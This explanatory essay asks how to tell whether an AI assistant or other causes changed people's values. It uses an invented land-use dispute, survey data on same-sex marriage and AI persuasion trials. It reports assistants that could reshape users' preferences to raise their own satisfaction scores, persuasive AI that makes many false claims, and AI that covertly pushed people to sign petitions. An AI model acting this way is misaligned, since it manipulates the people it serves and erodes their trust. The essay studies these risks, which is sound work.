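# Telling whether AI or something else changed people's values

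## Why the cause of a value change matters, and what "caused by AI" means

An AI system may act for one person or for many people who want different things. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human preferences and values, call the people or groups a system serves its principals. When principals change their minds after months or years of contact with the system, someone will want to know whether the system caused the change or it would have happened anyway. This is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate the effects of an event from things that only happened after it.

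An AI system that serves several principals needs definite goals, and a list of universal human values doesn't supply them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that as the number of principals grows, the preferences they all share shrink towards none, and the words everyone still agrees on, such as justice or welfare, are too vague to direct a machine. The principals therefore have to negotiate a shared target, which is a set of goals, weighted across principals, that they agree an AI should pursue. One model for this negotiation is the moral parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it for a single person torn between moral theories. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its weight, and the delegates bargain and then vote.

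In an invented case, two blocs in one region share an AI assistant that advises them on land use. Their shared target gives some weight to economic growth and some to conservation, and they have agreed to revise the weights if members' values change. On the day of the agreement, 400 of one bloc's 1,000 members put growth ahead of conservation. Two years later 520 do, and the bloc asks for a new target that favours growth. The other bloc replies that the assistant persuaded those members to change their minds.

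### What hangs on the cause

The other bloc's suspicion has a serious theoretical basis. If developers train an assistant to maximise its principals' satisfaction, it can raise its score by serving them better or by making them easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second route with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained on her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health, after which she eats badly and is content. In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores −100 but turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so over three or more steps a system that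 adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does best by converting him. Recommender systems that learn from clicks optimise something close to that sum. If plans for growth happen to be easier to deliver than plans for conservation, the blocs' assistant would get better marks from a bloc that had come to prefer growth, even if nobody intended that change.

Permanently holding an assistant to its users' original values doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that optimises for what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start. If Charlie initially endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he was bound to question them later. Similarly, a shared target that could never change would keep promoting a bloc's old values after the bloc had honestly reconsidered them. The blocs need some way to decide which changes to accept,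 and one of the first things they will want to know is what caused a change.

Without a way to tell whether AI changed people's values, anyone who stands to lose from a sincere change can easily blame it on the AI assistant. The people who changed have no good reply, because someone who thought the matter through and someone whom an AI steered may give identical survey answers, and both may be unaware of what changed their minds.

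Even if we were sure that the assistant caused the change, that would not settle whether the change should count. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change from permissible preference change and from manipulation, and points out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may welcome a new view that came from learning but disown the same view if they discover that a hidden technique produced it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also treats influence as normal, and proposes limits on its size and speed. In Kanwal and Tran's earlier research, students' educational preferences changed once someone corrected the mistaken folk theories behind them. If the assistant moved the bloc by correcting an error about, say, the cost of a reservoir, many people would call that help.

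### One person, two outcomes

Take one member of the bloc and call her Marta. Let Y be her answer at the end of the two years, counted as 1 if she puts growth first and 0 if she puts conservation first. Write Y(1) for the answer she would give after exposure to the assistant, meaning any contact that could influence her, and Y(0) for the answer she would give without it. (The number in brackets records the exposure, not the answer.) The effect of the exposure on Marta is

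Y(1) − Y(0).

It equals 1 if the assistant caused her to switch to growth, 0 if she would have given the same answer either way, and −1 if the assistant kept her with conservation when she would otherwise have switched to growth.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which built on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin, calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We learn her test score under that programme, but never what she would have scored under the standard one. Holland compares this with a case that seems easy, in which we flick a switch, the light comes on, and we feel sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. But that confidence rests on an assumption about lights, and we would lose it if the light had been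 flicking on and off all evening for no apparent reason. Marta's views on growth are much more like the faulty light, because they could have changed anyway.

Holland's "statistical solution" gives up on the single person and turns to the group. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the members, and since the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means,

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

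where E stands for the average over the group. The middle expression contains a quantity that nobody can observe for anyone. The last one contains two averages that can come from different people. Exposed members supply the first and unexposed members the second, provided that the two sets resemble each other in everything else that bears on the answer. Almost all the difficulty sits in that proviso. If members who were already warming to growth took up the assistant sooner, a comparison of users with non-users would credit the assistant with a gap that existed before it arrived.

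### Why before and after is not enough

The bloc's own past looks like a ready-made comparison, since the members before the agreement are at least roughly the same people. Suppose that, without the assistant, B per cent of the bloc would have put growth first after two years. Then the change between the surveys splits into two parts:

52 − 40 = (52 − B) + (B − 40).

The first bracket is the average effect of the assistant. The second is drift, the change that would have happened anyway. If B is 40, the assistant accounts for all 12 points. If B is 47, it accounts for 5, and if B is 52, for none. Support for growth might also have fallen to 35% without the assistant, in which case the effect is 17 points, more than the whole observed change. The two surveys show only that the effect and the drift add up to 12 points, not how large each one is.

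Holland gives two conditions under which the shortcut works. The first, temporal stability, is that a person's response without the exposure does not depend on the time of measurement. The second, causal transience, is that measuring the person earlier, without the exposure, does not change their later response. A careful scientist may be able to persuade colleagues that both conditions hold for a piece of laboratory equipment.

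Both conditions are doubtful for values. Kanwal and Tran collect the evidence against the first: societies' values shift as newer generations replace older ones, people reorganise their priorities as they age, and scarcity pushes people towards choices that bring immediate relief. In two years, a bloc can go through a recession. It can also gain and lose members, so the 40% and 52% may describe partly different people. Rewording a question can also change a percentage. Against the second condition, Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for their preferences helps form them. If so, the first survey may have started some members thinking about theirs. In a simulation, a programmer can run the same users again without the system and measure the drift, but nobody can do this with a real bloc.

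### Compared with what?

The unknown B is the counterfactual baseline, the level the bloc's values would have reached without the exposure. "Without the exposure" is vague, because people would have spent that time on something else. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if that other cause is just the absence of the first.

Carroll and colleagues write that anyone claiming a system influenced someone must answer "relative to what?" Their answer is how the person's preferences would have evolved had the system done nothing. On their definition, a system influences a person if it alters the probabilities of the different paths those preferences could take. Kanwal and Tran also compare a system with a reference policy, but they measure the distance between the average preference states under the two. The two definitions can disagree when extended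 to a group. An assistant that pushed half the bloc towards growth and the other half equally far towards conservation would leave the average unchanged. It would therefore score zero on Kanwal and Tran's measure but count as an influence on Carroll's definition.

The blocs have at least four comparisons to choose from.

| Comparison | What it would tell the blocs |
|---|---|
| No AI | Whether members would hold these values had the assistant never arrived |
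| A neutral AI, set up to take no side | Whether the slant of the advice moved them, over and above talking to a machine |
| A different AI | Whether picking this model over a competitor made a difference |
| A human adviser | Whether the assistant moved them further than the person who would have had the job |

An AI assistant's effect can depend on what it is compared with. The same assistant might have an effect of 8 points compared with no adviser, 0 compared with a competing model, and −2 compared with a persuasive human consultant, and all three figures could be correct.

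The choice of comparison can greatly change the measured effect of an AI tool. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports on a tool with which people co-write personalised what-if accounts of distant policy risks, and on how close those risks feel afterwards. Among participants with a favourable view of AI, the tool raised that feeling by 0.81 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) compared with a placebo, but by only 0.30 compared with a vignette, a short prepared scenario. Among participants with an unfavourable view, the gap was narrower, with increases of 0.76 and 0.53. A single figure for "the effect of the tool" would mean little unless the reader knew which comparison it came from.

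*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 American adults either talked through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or read a fixed text that drew on the same three models. This comparison isolates what conversation adds to reading. It cannot measure the effect of AI against no AI, because any influence shared by the text and the conversations cancels out. The paper also describes a trial by Teng and colleagues that compared a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgements with a neutral chat. That trial isolates the effect of deliberate persuasion, but does not show what a chatbot does when it helps someone deliberate without favouring a side.

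The right baseline depends on the complaint. The other bloc's charge that the assistant talked the members into it is about what would have happened without the assistant, so the comparison has to be with no AI. If the bloc had complained that the developer slanted this particular assistant, a neutral system or a competitor's would be the better baseline. Kanwal and Tran similarly say that the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as with addiction or discrimination, because leaving people alone lets the harm continue.

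"No AI" can mean that Marta doesn't use the assistant or that nobody has it. The other bloc has the second meaning in mind. Even if Marta never uses the assistant, she may hear its arguments from neighbours who use it every day. Researchers call this spillover. Her Y(0) in a bloc full of users may then be close to her Y(1), and comparing users with non-users inside the bloc would understate the assistant's effect.

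### Two causal questions

"What does exposure to this assistant do, on average?" and "Did this assistant cause this change?" sound alike, and people confuse them. Holland distinguishes the first kind of question, about the effects of causes, from the second, about the causes of effects. He focused on the first because statisticians know how to measure effects.

Suppose a good trial, run in a bloc just like this one, finds that two years of exposure raises support for growth by 5 points. That answers the first question but is only a start on the second. Among 1,000 people, an average effect of 5 points means a net gain of 50 supporters. The assistant could have won over 50 people and lost none, or won over 150 and driven 100 the other way. In the second case, three times as many of the present supporters owe their view to it, but the trial would give the same result. To judge how likely it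 is that the assistant caused Marta's change, we need what statisticians call the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a change which followed an exposure would not have happened without it. The average effect alone does not supply this.

For the bloc as a whole, the importance of the assistant's effect depends largely on the agreement's rules. If the weights change only when a majority supports growth, an effect of 3 points was decisive, because support would have been 49% without the assistant, whereas an effect of 1 point was not, because support would still have been 51%.

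A value change can also need both AI and another cause. Suppose a factory closed in the second year and Marta began to worry about jobs, and the assistant then gave her an argument for growth that she found convincing. If neither would have moved her alone, it makes no sense to ask what share of the change AI caused. In other cases, the effect is zero even though the assistant persuaded her. If it persuades her in March, but her brother would have done so in April, then Y(1) equals Y(0) at the end of the two years. Whether that is a defect in the definition depends on the purpose. For deciding the weights in a shared target, it seems right to ask where the bloc would have ended up without AI. A regulator looking into the developer's conduct might care that the assistant persuaded her in March.

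### Values, attitudes and what was on her mind

So far "values" has meant whatever the surveys measured, which could be at least three different things. Rahman and colleagues describe values as goals that hold across situations and whose importance people judge relative to other values. For example, a member might rank security above achievement in most of what she does. Attitudes concern a particular object, such as a new dam that a member opposes. People who share a value can still have different attitudes. Two members who both put security first can disagree about the dam because one wants protection from floods and the other fears a breach.

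The third thing is the set of values active in a single judgement. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner prefers to stay. The person cares about both advancement and the relationship, and which weighs more that evening depends partly on which has come up in conversation. They call this momentary ordering value priorities. A person's underlying hierarchy of values changes over years, but priorities respond to context and better predict the choice the person is about to make. An AI could therefore tip a decision by dwelling on one consideration, without changing the person's values. Kanwal and Tran likewise regard values as relatively persistent, and place them at the most abstract of four layers of preference, beyond short-term wants, practical goals and identity.

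Whether the bloc's 12-point shift shows a change in values depends on how it was measured. If the survey asked about one reservoir, it recorded an attitude. If it ran in the week of the factory closure, or went to members who had just finished a session with the assistant, it may have recorded little more than what was on their minds. A shift would be evidence of a change in values if it also appeared on farming, housing and transport and lasted some months. The blocs wrote their target to guide the assistant for years, so they have reason to base it on the lasting ordering of their values. A 12-point shift on a single reservoir would be a weak case for new weights, whatever caused it.

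## A large value change before chatbots: support for same-sex marriage

Judging whether a 12-point shift in two years is suspicious requires some idea of how fast opinions normally move. American support for same-sex marriage is a demanding benchmark because it is one of the largest changes of opinion on record in the US, and nearly all of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Support for same-sex marriage is an attitude rather than a value, but it is closely associated with a broader moral judgement about gay sex. Rosenfeld (2017) reports in *Moving a Mountain* that in 2006, 84% of Americans who saw nothing wrong with gay sex supported same-sex marriage, compared with 13% of those who called gay sex always wrong.

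### How far and how fast support moved

The best long series comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which interviews a new random sample of American adults every year or two. In 1988, 11.6% agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. Demo Memo (2013), a blog on demographic trends, lists later readings of 31% in 2004, 35% in 2006, 39% in 2008, 46% in 2010 and 49% in 2012. Support reached 59.2% in 2016, and ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* gives 63% as the latest figure available in 2025. The polling company Gallup words its question differently and gets higher numbers. It found 27% support in 1996 and a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023. Support had fallen to 65% by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026).

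To find out how unusual the rise was, Rosenfeld calculated the trend in 483 attitudes that the GSS had measured at least three times over ten years or more. The median attitude moved by 0.24 points a year, and 95% moved by less than 0.97. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year, and its total gain of more than 47 points was the largest in the data. Between 2004 and 2012, the largest change in support between consecutive two-yearly surveys was 7 points, from 2008 to 2010.

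These trends are averages over decades, which hide short bursts of change. In 1991, 77.4% of Americans told the GSS that gay sex was always wrong, but only 66.1% did in 1993. Rosenfeld connects this drop with Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, in which a leading national politician promised to support gay rights. Some bursts reverse. The share of Americans who named civil rights or race as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% during 1963, but was back below 20% by 1965. However, that question measures which issues are on people's minds rather than their values.

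Support for same-sex marriage has also fallen fast among Republicans. It stood at 22% in 2004, reached 55% in 2021 and 2022, and has since dropped to 37%, according to ZENIT's *Here's what the new 2026 Gallup study says about the decline* (2026). During that 18-point drop over four years, support among Democrats hardly changed. Some of the drop may come from people changing party rather than changing their minds. Sampling error also matters. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults in 2026, which gives a margin of error of 4 points either way for the whole sample, as Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) notes, and the margin for a single party is wider.

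Switching pollsters can produce a large apparent shift by itself. In July 2026 an Economist/YouGov poll put support at 54%, 11 points below Gallup's figure from May, according to Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*. Opposition was 32% in both polls, but 13% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", while 3% of Gallup's gave no opinion. Comparing the Gallup figure with the later YouGov one would therefore show a large drop in support that mostly reflects how the two companies handle undecided people.

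### Changing minds and changing members

A group's average can move because its members change their minds or because its membership changes. A country's membership changes mostly as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. Demographers call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is a set of people born around the same time.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 400 of whom support some policy. Over ten years, 100 of the older residents die, including 20 supporters, and 100 young people turn 18, of whom 60 are supporters. This exchange adds 40 supporters, or 4 points. Among the 900 adults who live there throughout, the number of supporters rises from 380 to 450, which adds another 7 points. Support in the town has gone from 40% to 51%, and the change splits as follows:

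11 = 0.1 × (60 − 20) + 0.9 × (50 − 42.2) = 4 + 7.

The first term is the share of the town that was replaced, multiplied by the gap in support between the newcomers and those who died. The second term is the share that stayed, multiplied by the change in their support.

Generational replacement is slow because only a small share of adults die or turn 18 each year. In May 2026, Gallup (2026) found 78% support for same-sex marriage among adults under 35 and 52% among those aged 55 and over. If 3% of adults die over two years and the same number turn 18, replacement adds only about 0.03 × 26 = 0.8 points to overall support.

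The GSS series surveys new people each time, so researchers track changes in opinion by birth cohort rather than by individual. Support among baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964, rose from 14% in 1988 to 43% in 2012. The oldest boomers were only 66 in 2012, so deaths can explain little of that rise.

In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) estimated how much of the change came from within cohorts and how much from cohort replacement. They fitted a linear model that predicts a person's answer from survey year and birth year. Multiplying the slope for survey year by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying the slope for birth year by the rise in the average birth year gives the contribution of replacement. They used the share of people who called gay sex "not wrong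 at all", because the GSS has tracked it since 1973. That share rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

| Period | Change within cohorts (points) | Cohort replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The two columns do not add up exactly to the observed change, because a straight line only approximates it. Cohort replacement contributed between a quarter and half a point a year throughout, while change within cohorts went from slightly negative to 1.3 points a year. The first row shows that a flat average can hide opposing changes. Opinion barely moved from 1973 to 1991, but existing cohorts were becoming less tolerant while more tolerant ones replaced the oldest.

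Using statistical decompositions, the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about a third of the change in support for same-sex marriage to cohort replacement, in which younger generations replace older ones. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used GSS answers from 13,483 adults, also found that the rise came mainly from a change across all ages rather than from new generations.

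### Why age, period and cohort cannot be fully separated

Views within a cohort may change because of events or because its members grow older. Researchers therefore distinguish age effects, which come with getting older; period effects, which influence everyone alive at a given time; and cohort effects, which last for life among people born at a given time.

Suppose surveys find 40% support at every age in 2010 and 50% at every age in 2020. The events of that decade may have moved everyone by 10 points. The figures would fit equally well if events had no effect, each year of ageing added a point, and each birth year started a point higher than the one before. In 2010, a 50-year-old would have gained 20 points more from ageing than a 30-year-old but started 20 points lower, so their support would be the same. Collecting more surveys would not show which explanation is right.

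The difficulty is a matter of algebra. A person's age A equals the survey year P minus the birth year C, so A − P + C = 0. If support depends on the three through slopes a, p and c, then for any number k,

aA + pP + cC = (a + k)A + (p − k)P + (c + k)C.

Every choice of k gives different age, period and cohort effects but identical predictions. Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge that their method does not solve this problem. Their replacement column mixes cohort effects with age effects, and their within-cohort column mixes period effects with age effects.

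Researchers can still learn from sudden changes in a trend, because the algebra only hides straight-line trends. After 1991, Americans in every birth cohort became more tolerant of gay people, having become less tolerant for years. Ageing is very unlikely to have reversed its effect on everyone at the same moment, so something that happened in the early 1990s probably changed their attitudes.

The cause is harder to identify. Rosenfeld attributes the change to Clinton's campaign and the many gay people who came out to friends and family in that decade. Kranjac and Wagmiller add gay characters on television, the reframing of the debate around civil rights, and the legalisation of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts and then in other states, but they do not claim to know which of these caused the change. All the proposed causes are period effects, and they overlap.

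If an AI assistant influenced adults of all ages, its influence would be a period effect, mixed in with the effects of elections, court rulings and recessions in the same years. If young people used it far more than older people, part of its influence might look like a cohort effect. The fall in Republican support since 2022 coincides almost exactly with the spread of chatbots, but also with campaigns by conservative churches and lawmakers against same-sex marriage and with bitter arguments about transgender rights. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, since Democrats had access to the same chatbots and their support hardly changed. But the polls cannot rule out that AI affected the two parties differently.

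### How often adults change their minds for good

Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so they show directly who changed. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used three GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, each of which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. They compared a model in which each person's answers vary around a settled disposition with one in which people update, so that a change of mind becomes their new starting point. The first and second answers should predict the third equally well if dispositions are settled, but the second should predict it better if people update.

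One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them were switching at random, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that they have evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. This is a low estimate. If everyone who had truly changed kept the new answer, and half of the others repeated it by chance, 37 people would have truly changed, which is still under 2%.

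There was no evidence of updating on about 40% of the 183 items. For most items, less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the figure never exceeded 5%. Gay rights was an exception, with evidence of updating on all six questions. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising in those years, but mostly through cohort replacement, so two similar national trends can have different causes.

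Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge limits to their method. Careless answers look the same as temporary changes of mind, which makes real updating harder to detect. A more serious limit for studying AI is that the method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone equally in the same direction, because it looks at how people's answers differ from one another. If an assistant nudged every user 3 points towards growth on a 100-point scale, their test would miss it.

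Others doubt that adults' views are so settled. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) examined 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 and call the inflexible older person a stereotype that persists despite evidence that older people learn and reassess their views. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, and that longer ones increasingly show people changing after major transitions in their lives. Four years is a short time to observe such transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the dispute to researchers having asked whether people change rather than how much. Judging a particular shift requires knowing how much people change, and even the critics' evidence mostly concerns change over many years.

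### Judging a 12-point shift in two years

A judge can compare a shift like the one in the invented bloc with the figures for public opinion on same-sex marriage. The average rates here cover two years.

| Change in opinion | Points per two years |
|---|---|
| Median GSS attitude | 0.5 |
| Fastest 5% of GSS attitudes | more than 1.9 |
| Support for same-sex marriage, average 1988–2016 | 3.5 |
| Support for same-sex marriage, 2008–2010 | 7 |
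| Republican support for same-sex marriage, 2022–2026 | −9 |
| Belief that gay sex is always wrong, 1991–1993 | −11 |

A 12-point shift is therefore very unusual. It is more than three times the average pace of the most dramatic attitude change in the GSS, and generational turnover would account for only about one of the 12 points. If the membership stayed the same, at least 12% of people must have changed sides. That is more than double the highest rate of lasting change that Kiley and Vaisey found on any question, and it still exceeds the highest rate on the less cautious count.

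But a fast shift does not point to AI in particular. Opinion about gay sex moved almost as far between 1991 and 1993, before conversational AI existed, so the judge should treat the size of the shift as evidence that something happened to the group and then look for the cause. Comparing the shift with long-run averages also makes it look rarer than it is, because averaging over decades smooths out bursts that show up in two-year windows. Disputes also arise over the opinions that moved, and a group that tracks hundreds of opinions can expect a few to move quickly for reasons unrelated to its AI assistant.

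The judge should also check whether the same people answered both times. A political bloc's membership can change much faster than a country's. If a fifth of its members were replaced by people 60 points more favourable to growth, the bloc's average would rise by 12 points without anyone changing their mind. Kiley and Vaisey warn against inferring lasting change from two surveys, even of the same people, because two surveys cannot distinguish it from a passing change. A third survey a year later would help, since a passing mood should have faded by then.

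## Persuasion trials: randomly assigning people to argue with an AI

The bloc's surveys cannot show how members would have answered without the assistant, because every member had access to it. In a persuasion trial, researchers randomly assign some people to argue with an AI and use the rest as a control group to estimate how the first group would have answered without it.

### How random assignment supplies the baseline

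Most of these trials follow the same steps. Imagine one with 2,000 people and the statement "The region should build a new reservoir."

1. Everyone rates their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100.
2. A computer picks 1,000 people at random to talk to an AI that has instructions to win them over to the reservoir. The other 1,000 talk to an AI about something unrelated, such as artificial sweeteners.
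3. Each person exchanges messages with their AI for about ten minutes.
4. Everyone rates the statement again.

Suppose the average rises from 50 to 62 among people who argued about the reservoir, and from 50 to 53 among people who chatted about sweeteners. The sweetener group heard no case for the reservoir, so its 3-point rise is drift. The effect of the argument is 62 − 53 = 9 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the reservoir group alone would give 12.

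The subtraction works because of the random pick. Let Z be 1 for people whom the computer sent to the persuasive AI and 0 for the rest, and read the vertical bar as "among people with". Then

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The first step holds because researchers see one group's answers with the argument and the other group's without it. The second holds because the pick did not depend on anyone's current or future opinions. People who were already warming to the reservoir had the same chance of landing in either group, and so did people who would read an article about drought the next day. Random assignment therefore balances influences that the researchers never thought to measure, which a comparison of users with non-users inside the bloc cannot do.

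The two groups will still differ a little by chance, and adjusting for people's first ratings reduces this error. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and people's two ratings correlate at 0.9. With 1,000 people in each group, the raw difference is typically off by about 1.1 points. Adjusting for the first rating cuts that error to about 0.5.

The control group has a neutral chat with the AI for the same amount of time, so the trial measures only the effect of the argument.

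Dropouts can undo the balance that random assignment creates, because the people who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other. Researchers therefore report how many people left after assignment and check whether the result still holds under unfavourable assumptions about them.

### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Up to 3.5% of participants left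 after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions, but the main results held when the researchers assumed that those who left had not changed their minds.

The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position, but the figure varied with the model. A March 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, while an August 2024 release of the same model moved them 8.6. The researchers attributed this gap to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Using ten times more computing power in the initial training would add only about 1.6 points. For the blocs, this means a routine update could change how strongly their assistant influences people, so a trial of last year's version may not apply to this year's.

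A conversation with the AI was also more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for the larger GPT-4.5.

Personalising the AI's arguments to each participant added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, though many people fear that AI will persuade this way. The researchers personalised the arguments by giving some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party.

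The instructions made a larger difference. Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The most successful, to present facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values produced a smaller shift than the plain instruction. Across all eight, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

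Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy was only 62% when it was told to argue from facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved people by 15.9 points, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly 30% of them were inaccurate. A bloc member who changed her mind after such a conversation would have heard six or seven false claims, which gives her a reason to disown the change.

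### Against human experts, campaign adverts and other models

The blocs could have compared the AI with a human adviser or with a different AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the first kind of comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four trials between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Three of the trials measured attitudes to ten UK policy statements. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

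| Human persuaders | Their effect against a neutral chat (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was thus about 13 points against a neutral chat but only 4 to 6 against a skilled human.

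These points measure average movement along an agreement scale, whereas the bloc's 12 points were a share of members who changed sides. The trials also measured how many people changed sides, which allows a rough comparison. Among people who opposed a statement at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various kinds of human. Some of them might have changed sides after a neutral chat too, so 48% may overstate the share the AI persuaded.

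The AI's advantage came from speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and it tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

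Evidence from another team is mixed on whether information makes AI more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. Across all the models, an instruction to use information worked no better than a plain one. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Sources and numbers in the conversations had no clear association with attitude change, but calls to action had a strong one. The amount of information may therefore matter only for some models and topics.

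Chen and his co-authors counted the share of people who supported a policy, as the bloc's survey did. On college fees for illegal immigrants, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 points and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% of people and Grok 4 shifted 10.7%, so the choice of model alone made a 6-point difference. The models were also better at arguing for the two policies than against them, but different people heard each side, so differences between the audiences may explain the gap. Chen and his co-authors measured all these outcomes right after the chat ended.

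### What is left after a month, and after ten

The share of an effect that remains later is at least as important to the blocs as its immediate size. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The trials comparing the AI with human experts had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policy statements again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5%, and could no longer be distinguished from zero.

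The lower persistence is probably due to the longer wait. The two results also suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, only about 0.01% of it (0.4¹⁰) would be left after ten months. Most of the immediate shift may plausibly come from arguments that are still fresh in people's minds, with a small part being a lasting change of view. That would fit Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults rarely change their minds for good.

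Other explanations remain possible, because the trials used different models, issues and participants. The data are also compatible with a remaining effect of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original. Some of the control group may have been persuaded later. If people who chatted about something neutral in October heard the same arguments from friends in March, the gap between the groups would shrink even if the people the AI persuaded had not changed their minds back.

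About two-thirds of the participants in these three trials took part in the follow-up. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, which makes a biased sample less likely. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main trials but not for this analysis, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

In the fourth trial, participants received a £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either conversation.

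### Changing what people think and changing what they do

People show their values in what they do as well as in their survey answers, and AI may influence the two differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to encourage UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, while hiding that aim. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate page. Across two trials with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

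The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first trial, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second trial, it was 0.18. Neither differs reliably from zero, but these are weak tests. With only eight strategies, the second trial's data would fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Those strategies also had similar effects on signing, raising it by between 16 and 24 points, which makes a correlation with attitude change harder to detect.

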